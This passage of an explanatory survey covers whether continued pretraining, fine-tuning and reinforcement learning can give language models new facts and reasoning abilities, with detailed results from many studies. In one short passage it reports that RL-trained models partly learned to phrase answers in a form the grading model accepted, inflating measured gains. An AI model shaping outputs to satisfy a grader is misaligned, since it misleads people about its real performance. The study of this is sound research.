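Shared weights also matter within a single answer. The contractor's two sentences come to about 20 tokens, and a probability of one in a billion is roughly 0.35 per token, so none of the individual choices is unusual. If rewarding other short, simple explanations raises each of the 20 probabilities to 0.7, the probability of the two sentences rises to $0.7^{20}$, or about one in 1,250. They are then 800,000 times as likely, even though the model has never written them. At 16 answers per visit, the model should produce them within about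 80 visits to the prompt, and training can then reward them directly.

An answer can also have a one-in-a-billion probability because of a single token. A model whose training data never included a certain person's surname may be likely to produce the rest of a sentence containing it, yet give the name almost no probability. Rewarding similar sentences would make all the other words more likely but leave the name's probability unchanged.

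## Which route can give a model facts it did not know?

Continued pretraining can give a model new facts if the training text restates each one in many ways. Supervised fine-tuning can too, but as the model learns the new facts, it starts making mistakes about ones it had already learned. Reinforcement learning mostly helps a model recall facts it learned earlier, and can add a new fact only if the model produces it by chance.

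Researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by asking it the same question many times. If it never answers correctly, they count the fact as unknown. This test is practical but sometimes wrong, because a model may have stored a fact and still almost never produce it.

### Continued pretraining on many versions of a fact

Training a model on a book does not always teach it the book's contents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, and it then answered questions about them less accurately than before. They suggest that heavy training on such a small and unusual sample of English may damage the model's general abilities. Another possible reason they give is that the books state each fact in only a few ways, while a model may need to see hundreds or thousands of versions of a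 fact to learn it.

The wording matters because the pretraining loss only trains a model to predict the next word from the words before it. The sentence "Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind" trains the model to name the movement after reading the founder's name. The question "Who founded Science of Mind?" requires it to name the founder after reading the movement's name. Models that learn a fact in one direction often fail when a question asks for it in the other, a problem called the reversal curse. Text that states the same fact in many ways, with different parts of it coming first, trains the model to produce it in many contexts.

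Yang, Band and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write more text about the books. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. Then, with the document still in the prompt, it discusses how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for other combinations. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the books contain. The team trained Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, on this text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the books, without giving it the books. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Training on repeated paraphrases of the books helped much less.

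The main alternative to training is retrieval, in which software searches the books for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. With retrieval, the original Llama model scored 60.4%. Training on the synthetic text therefore gave the model about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave.

Most of the new knowledge seems to have come from the books themselves, rather than from things GPT-4 already knew about them and could have added. Without the text in front of it, GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly, fewer than the much smaller model trained on its writing.

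Yang, Band and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of what the extra text adds. It treats people and concepts as points, and each stated fact as a link from one point to another. Training on the books stores only the links that they state. EntiGraph picks two points and, if a chain of links leads from one to the other, writes down the connections, so the trained model can also store links that the books only imply. If each point has $\lambda$ outgoing links on average and there are very many points, the share of pairs that the model can eventually learn is

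$$(1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{where } \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho - 1)},$$

taking the smallest solution for $\rho$. With two links per point, $\rho$ is about 0.20 and the share is about 63%. More synthetic text brings the model closer to this limit but can't take it any further, because no chain connects the remaining pairs. In this account the synthetic text rearranges the knowledge in the books and adds none of its own.

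Two years later, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, outperformed retrieval on the same questions. Existing methods of generating synthetic text stopped improving accuracy before the model matched retrieval, even with hundreds of millions of tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy kept rising when they mixed synthetic documents with synthetic questions and answers in equal amounts. It rose slightly more when they had the generator focus each document on a particular question, which made the topics more varied.

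| | Yang, Band and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Synthetic tokens | 455 million | 700 million |
| Accuracy after training, without the books | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy of the original model with retrieval | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy with both | 62.6% | 69.7% |

The starting models and the retrieval systems differ, so scores are comparable only within each column. Han and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen3 8B, and two more sets of documents, one medical and one financial. Training beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of model and document set. The exception was Qwen3 on the financial documents, which scored 55.5% after training and 58.8% with retrieval.

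Han and colleagues tested why questions and answers help when the documents already contain the facts. They combined documents about the original stories and articles with questions about medical records, and this worked better than the documents alone. Medical questions can't teach a model what happens in a science fiction story, so they must have helped it use what it had learned from the documents. Questions about the stories helped even more, presumably because they also contained relevant facts. A model that fails a question after continued pretraining may therefore have stored the answer without being able to recall it.

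In some of these experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own training text with the source document in its prompt. Continued pretraining can therefore add facts to a model even when the model writes the training text, as long as the facts come from an outside source.

Han and colleagues estimate that, to match retrieval, the method needs about 102 times as many synthetic tokens as the source documents contain for a 14-billion-parameter model, and 813 times as many for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It still takes little computation by the standards of the field. They estimate that their most compute-intensive run, including writing the text, would take less than a day on a single high-end graphics processor, assuming perfect efficiency.

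### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

SFT normally presents a fact as the answer to one question. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when the model doesn't know the facts in those answers. They used Google's base model PaLM 2-S and questions generated from the Wikidata database. They sampled 170 answers to each question, varying the worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. About 36% of the facts were unknown. For example, the model didn't know that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, and its guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico.

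They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on separate validation questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model could answer every training question, but its accuracy on other questions had fallen, and the drop was larger when the training set contained more unknown facts.

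A linear formula fits the test accuracy, in percent, well across all these runs ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them costs about four percentage points. The test questions concern facts that don't appear in the training set, so the model can only answer them from what it learned in pretraining. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on nothing but unknown facts, accuracy on the test questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 96% at the best stopping point to 56% at the end.

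Learning facts the model already partly knew had the opposite effect. The best results came from training on questions the model answered correctly only some of the time. Training on facts it already recalled reliably helped less, because it then did worse on those it recalled less reliably. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it.

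That conclusion came from a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern. The smaller Qwen model learned 95% of 8,000 unknown facts. During training, its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93% as it got used to the question format, then fell to 78%. When the team left out the unknown facts, accuracy on the already known facts stayed high.

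SFT can therefore add many facts. But this 95% measures how often the model correctly answers the questions it trained on, in the same words. Yang, Band and colleagues tested their model on questions that did not appear in its training text, which is a harder test of whether it can use what it learned. A model that learned from SFT that Benedict is in Hubbard County might still fail to name Benedict when asked for places in that county.

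### Does SFT teach a model to guess?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an influential explanation of these errors in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. In his account, pretraining leaves the model with something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning teaches it to turn that graph into answers. Suppose the training data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to look up the fact and report it. But if another question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never come across the film, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to give a confident name even when it has nothing to look up.

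Goldberg, who sets out the argument at greater length, describes two possible outcomes. The model may memorise the answer "Solo", which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise from the example, as developers hope it will from most of their data, and learn to make things up. The contractor who writes the answers can't avoid the problem, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. If the contractor instead writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold a fact.

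Schulman expected distillation to cause the same problem. When a small model trains on ChatGPT's answers, many will contain facts that ChatGPT has learned and the small model hasn't. The small model should learn to sound as well informed as ChatGPT, and hallucinate more often as a result.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem, on this view, because the score depends on whether the model's own answer is right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, so training pushes it to answer in those cases and abstain in the rest. This works only if wrong answers score lower than abstaining. If both earn 0 and a correct answer earns 1, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and training will encourage the model to guess at everything.

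Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two good objections. One is that the argument treats the model's stored facts as fixed during fine-tuning. If training changes all the weights, "Solo" may become one of the facts the model knows. The other is that the SFT models in the InstructGPT experiments hallucinated less than the RLHF models, though someone pointed out in reply that this was true only at the largest size. But the InstructGPT team measured hallucination on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains all the information an answer should use. Schulman's argument is about questions a model has to answer from memory, so those results don't test it.

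Later experiments partly support his argument. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two of them. In one, Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers to unknown questions in its training data. This is close to what Schulman predicted. In the other, Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts. This looks more like a side effect of storing the fact than a habit of guessing.

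Gekhman and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from Schulman's account. They replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half of the training questions were unknown, the model trained on the real answers fell from 43.0% accuracy to 38.8% as training went on. The model trained to abstain answered a little under 60% of the questions. It got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not change with longer training. This is expected if the harm came from training on answers the model couldn't have known. It doesn't show whether the cause is a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts, because the new labels remove both the guesses and the new facts.

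Kaplan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two. They invented places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had plausible names such as "Bergadena", made by joining parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If SFT teaches a general habit of guessing, both kinds of place should do similar harm, since the model knows nothing about either. The model learned up to a million invented facts of each kind perfectly. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts with plausible names, but never by more than 4 points with codes.

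The team then made the invented names less like real ones by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of code. The more similar the model's internal representations of the invented and real places were before training, the more real facts it forgot. With 10,000 new facts, the model lost 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for plausible names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, in which each place has a vector $k$ and each country a vector $u$. The score of a country for a place depends on how strongly the memory links the two. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country $y$ for Milan by

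$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The second factor measures how similar the two places are to the model. If it is large, the step also pushes Milan towards Greece. If it is close to zero, as it is for a random code, Milan is unaffected. After enough such pushes, the model may place Milan in Greece.

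This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the errors in this setting. It is weaker evidence against Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues count only mistakes on questions that the model used to answer correctly, and Schulman's argument is mainly about questions that it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess when it sees a random code and still be careful with ordinary names. Testing Schulman's prediction directly would require asking the trained model about real places it doesn't know and counting how often it guesses when it could have said that it didn't know.

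If interference is the cause, developers can reduce it while still teaching the model new facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. The loss of old facts fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones. They also prevented nearly all learning of new facts by training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model still learned the question format, but only 1% of the unknown facts.

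### Reinforcement learning on factual questions

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, asked whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's memory for facts when the model has no chance to reason. They told the model to answer each question with a single name or phrase. It gave five answers to every training question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each with the known correct answer and scored it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They then used these scores as rewards to train the model with GRPO. This is RLVR, so it should be better suited to learning facts than RLHF.

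They also removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, even if the wording differed, so the model could not learn the answer to a test question from rewards during training.

The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B on four public sets of factual questions, one per column. One of them, SimpleQA, is deliberately difficult.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
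|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT on the correct answers | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning also gave the best results on the first three sets for the two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B gained just as much on Natural Questions, going from 34.6% to 49.6%. Using PPO instead of GRPO made little difference. Training on one set of questions usually improved accuracy on the others too, so the models were not just learning what kind of answer each set tends to have.

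SFT quickly taught the models the answers to the training questions, but the test left those facts out, so the poor SFT scores don't show that SFT can't add facts. The table compares how much each method improves access to everything else the model knows. SFT sometimes improved this too. On PopQA, it gave Llama most of the gain that reinforcement learning did, and gave Qwen nearly all of it. Yang, Zang and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own current answers, including the wrong ones, which rejection sampling throws away.

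Some of the measured gain may come from the way the models phrased their answers. To check the judge, people graded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted an answer that they rejected, so the models had not learned to get wrong answers past it. But it rejected some correct answers, more often before training than after. The judge accepted 45 answers from before training and 59 from after, a gain of 14, while the human graders accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. These samples are too small to show exactly how much of the improvement was real, but they suggest that the trained models had partly learned to give answers in a form the judge recognised.

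### Why this looks like recall

The rest of the improvement must come from information that the models already had, because training never gave them the answers to the test questions. Yang, Zang and colleagues looked for this information by sampling 128 answers to each test question from the original model. Where the original model's most likely answer was wrong, training was more likely to fix the mistake if the correct answer had appeared more often among the 128. The trained model was right about half the time when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% of the time when it had never appeared.

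They also compared the models by pass@k, giving each up to 256 attempts at a question. The trained model often did as well with one or two attempts as the original did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original model usually caught up. It could already produce the correct answers, but a user asking once would rarely see them. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers barely helped, because the correct answer was usually less common than some wrong one.

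The results on SimpleQA fit this explanation. All three models started at about 5% or below, and none of the methods made a meaningful difference. Reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reward in training, and the models probably had few of the tested facts stored, so better recall could not help much.

The original model had never answered about 18% of the training questions correctly in 128 attempts. Training on these questions alone recovered about 83% of the improvement from training on the full set. This is the most surprising result because reinforcement learning needs a correct answer to reward. Training on an equal number of questions that the model answered correctly some of the time recovered 70%, and an equal number that it usually got right recovered 31%.

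The GRPO update helps explain this because it reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. In a group of five, a single correct answer has an advantage of 2, while four correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 each. On the questions where all 128 attempts had failed, the average reward started close to zero and rose steadily during training, so the model did find some of the answers.

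### What 128 attempts cannot show

A model can contain an answer that it doesn't give in 128 attempts. If it has a 1 in 200 chance of giving the correct answer each time, it will miss it in all 128 attempts about 53% of the time. In the experiment by Yang, Zang and colleagues, the model went through the training questions eight times and gave five answers each time, for a total of 40 attempts per question. Even if it didn't improve during training, it would have an 18% chance of finding such an answer at least once. Across a couple of thousand such questions, training would have a correct answer to reinforce on several hundred. The 170 attempts that Gekhman and colleagues used to define unknown facts have the same limitation, so the model may have stored some of those facts but rarely been able to recall them.

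A correct answer doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, either. There are about 200 countries, so a model that knows nothing about Bergadena and names a country at random will also be right about once in 200 attempts. Nobody could tell this model from one with a weak memory of the right country by looking only at their answers. The original model usually catches up after 256 attempts, but this only suggests that it already knew the facts, because some of its successes will be lucky guesses.

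Reinforcement learning can add a fact if the model happens to guess it. If the model guesses "Greece" for Bergadena and is rewarded often enough, it will come to give that answer reliably. It has then learned something it didn't know, and the information came from the reward. This could have happened with some of the training questions in *Beyond Reasoning*, but it can't explain the improvement on the test questions, since a lucky guess about one place doesn't reveal where another is.

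However, learning facts from rewards is much slower than learning them through SFT. A model that guesses countries at random needs about 200 attempts, on average, to find the right one for each invented place. To learn the million facts that Kaplan and colleagues taught through SFT, it would have to produce about 200 million answers just to guess each one correctly once. Countries are also an easy case because there are so few. The model might never guess the name of Bergadena's mayor, whereas a single document could state it.

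RLHF is less suited than RLVR to teaching facts in this way, because the reward model has to prefer the right answer, and the people who trained it may not have known that answer. According to The Decoder, Schulman made a similar point about OpenAI's reward model, which was trained on rankings and so rewarded answers that sounded convincing to people who often couldn't check them.

### Exam scores and withheld documents

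OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. If RLHF had taught GPT-4 many facts useful in exams, the RLHF model should have scored clearly higher.

*Beyond Reasoning* used a different kind of test, which may explain why it found large gains and this comparison did not. A multiple-choice exam includes the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. If reinforcement learning mainly makes stored facts easier to recall, it should help most when the model has to produce a name itself and least when the name is already in the question. OpenAI's RLHF also aimed to make GPT-4 follow instructions and behave well, and did not reward correct answers to thousands of factual questions. The comparison therefore shows that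 this training added little exam knowledge, but not what training with a different reward could do.

Researchers can also test where facts come from by withholding them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models lacked the withheld knowledge but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after pretraining.

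This fits with the difficulty of teaching a model new facts from raw documents. Models learn a fact poorly from text that mentions it only once or twice, and pretraining normally makes up for this with a large volume of text. Restoring a fact is easier when a model has only learned not to use it, since a little training can make it usable again. The filtered models had lost the facts, but they could still understand and use the withheld information when it appeared in their prompt, for instance in web search results.

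## Can reinforcement learning produce abilities the base model lacked?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it could almost never solve before, even with a thousand attempts at each. In the clearest demonstrations, the model could already perform the separate steps, and training taught it to combine them. On standard maths and coding tests, though, most of the gain in small open models comes from solutions the base model already found occasionally.

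Nearly all the evidence comes from RLVR, because an automatic check can mark thousands of attempts cheaply.

### Measuring ability with pass@k

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that rate to 50%. Pass@1, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, rises from 1% to 50%. Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, rises from about 92% to almost exactly 100%. The 92% shows that the base model could already usually solve the problem given enough attempts, though the pass@1 scores alone might suggest that reinforcement learning gave it a new ability.

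Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. They then average this over all the problems in a test. Because of this averaging, a trained model can have a higher pass@1 than its base model but a lower pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each problem in a 100-problem test 1% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 80% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises from 1% to 48%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 60%.

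At large $k$, lucky guesses can inflate pass@$k$. Answers in the AIME, an American high-school maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of 64%. One correct answer among a thousand attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problem, unless someone checks the working. Programming problems are less vulnerable to this, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

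### Solutions the base model could already find

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR. The maths experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME. Other experiments covered models trained to write code and to solve maths problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models matched and then outscored them. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$.

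They closely tracked one GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems. The table shows the model's scores, in percent, on 821 similar problems held out from training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Average accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell. The same happened on the training problems. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results after 150 steps.

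Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19 of those 23 and no others. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every $k$, as one would expect if the stronger model's text had added something new.

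Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems to rule out lucky guesses. On a grade-school test, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved. They then checked the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, and found at least one valid solution for five out of six problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case.

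These judgements are less certain than they sound. One of the two AIME solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. In a problem about the possessions of 900 residents of a town, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and so reaches the right answer, 73. But the coding results don't depend on anyone reading the working, and they show the same pattern as the maths.

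Nobody outside the company knows what Qwen's pretraining data contained, which weakens this kind of study. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included solved maths problems in three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary prose. When they then trained the models on grade-school problems with reinforcement learning, one format came to dominate the answers within the first pass through the problems, and accuracy also rose most then. The smaller models usually settled on TinyGSM, the simpler of the code formats, and the larger ones on prose.

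Reinforcement learning usually favored the format that was most accurate at the start, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, a small model at first wrote 62% of its answers in the other code format and 28% in TinyGSM, and training switched it to TinyGSM. The team then doubled the amount of the other format in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar mix of answers, and TinyGSM was still more accurate. This time, however, reinforcement learning amplified the less accurate format the model had learned in pretraining, and final accuracy was lower.

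A change of format doesn't easily explain another result from the same study. After reinforcement learning on grade-school problems alone, the larger models gained between 4 and 10 points on MATH-500, a harder test. On AIME problems, their pass@1 improved little or not at all, but their pass@64 went up. Training on easy problems apparently strengthened skills that harder problems also need.

### Problems the base model could not solve

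In a blog post on *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues object that the gap between the base model and the RL-trained model closes at large $k$ only on tasks where the base model already does well. On one of the tests that Yue and colleagues used, the base model solved 96.2% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256), which leaves little room for any method to expand what it can solve.

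Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed a task to avoid this, in which the model had to predict what certain functions do to a string of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ writes it twice, $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "cbacba". The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training, and then practised combinations of them with reinforcement learning. They report that it learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew the basic operations of that task. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

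However, the model had to practise combining functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions made it better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Longer training can't be enough on its own, though, because pass@256 kept falling throughout the 450 steps that Yue and colleagues measured.

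What happens before reinforcement learning may matter more. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), applying it directly to these checkpoints could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at larger $k$, whereas SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of answers. This suggests that some of the narrowing attributed to reinforcement learning depends on the SFT before it. SFT can't explain the maths results of Yue and colleagues, however, because their models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

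Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, a setting in which they could check every step. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward only if its output was in the correct format and ended with the right letter. In the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than 256 tokens.

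Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It used shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a", which combines the two rules above. It had seen only single rules in pretraining, but it could still earn rewards from the start because 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve with single rules. It first became more reliable at applying these rules. Shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single rules.

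Rejection sampling improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues' explanation is that rejection sampling trains the model to repeat the whole of a successful answer, including any mistakes. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it discourages a habit that is more common in failures than in successes.

The team got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After they used SFT to teach it single simplifications, it rarely solved problems that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such problems within 16 attempts. It also correctly used one kind of shortcut that it had never needed in training, on 7 of the 9 circuits where the team tested it.

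The token limit contributed to these results, because with more tokens the original models might have solved the hard problems one step at a time. But the shortcuts were new, and the trained models had built them from rules they already knew.

### How better steps produce new solutions

A simple calculation shows how reinforcement learning can reweight what a model already does and still produce solutions that nobody could have sampled before. Suppose a proof has forty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The chance that it gets all forty right is $0.5^{40}$, or about one in a trillion. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the chance is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, and the model should complete the proof in about eight attempts. By any feasible pass@k test, the model has gained an ability that it lacked. Yet it could already perform every step, and training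 has not even doubled the probability of any of them. (The contractor's sentences about the moon landing became more likely in the same way.)

Training a model to write forty-step proofs can start with rewards for shorter problems. If only complete forty-step proofs were rewarded, the model would never earn a reward, because it would never produce one. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a four-step problem once in 16 attempts. Once training has raised the rate to 80% per step, it can solve ten-step problems 11% of the time, and at 90% it can solve twenty-step problems 12% of the time. At each stage, it succeeds often enough for training to continue.

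This assumes that long problems use the same steps as short ones and that mistakes are independent. A real model also has to select which step to take, and it can sometimes detect and correct a mistake.

Several experiments have found this kind of progress from shorter problems to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on the pairs, rather than on single problems, raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning made the model better at games with more numbers than it had trained on, and at games that required arranging the calculation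 in ways it had not seen.

Another way to provide early rewards is to give partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single AIME problem, which the model originally solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10%. When another model also gave credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92%.

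Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. But with a success rate of 3.9%, the original model would have had a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. In a harder test, they used a version of the model that they had trained away from the correct answer until it never gave it. With partial credit, this version relearned some intermediate results but never solved the problem. The experiment shows that partial credit can make learning much more effective, but it doesn't show a model going from no solutions to a complete one.

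### When training finds nothing to reward

Qu tries to predict when reinforcement learning will work by first measuring how often the model produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts, and how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning can make its solutions more frequent, which Qu calls amplification. If it can perform the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, Qu calls it composition-limited. A model that can't perform some of the steps is acquisition-limited, and may need more documents or worked examples before reinforcement learning can help.

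Qu tested this on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 9 becomes 2. For example, adding three to the first digit of 48213 gives 78213, and moving the first digit to the end then gives 82137. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and the model earned a reward only if all its work was correct. Qu used SFT to prepare different versions of three small models, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, in percent.

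| Taught by SFT | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |

The version that had learned the two operations separately could perform each one perfectly, but reinforcement learning could not teach it to combine them because its attempts never earned a reward. With 100 examples that combined them, it succeeded occasionally. Reinforcement learning then raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it could solve many problems that it had failed in 64 attempts before. With 300 examples, there was less left to learn, and most of the improvement was in pass@1.

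Qwen2.5-1.5B gave similar results, but Gemma-3-1B did not. After learning the operations separately, it too failed every attempt at the 150 test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. At that rate, there is a 64% chance of seeing no successes in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems. A model that gets no correct answers in a test may therefore still find some during training, as also happened with factual questions that models had never answered correctly in 128 attempts.

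Qu's second measurement was less useful. Versions that learned the second operation only from combined examples used it correctly in some complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to do it alone. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that testing the steps separately gives better predictions than testing complete solutions.

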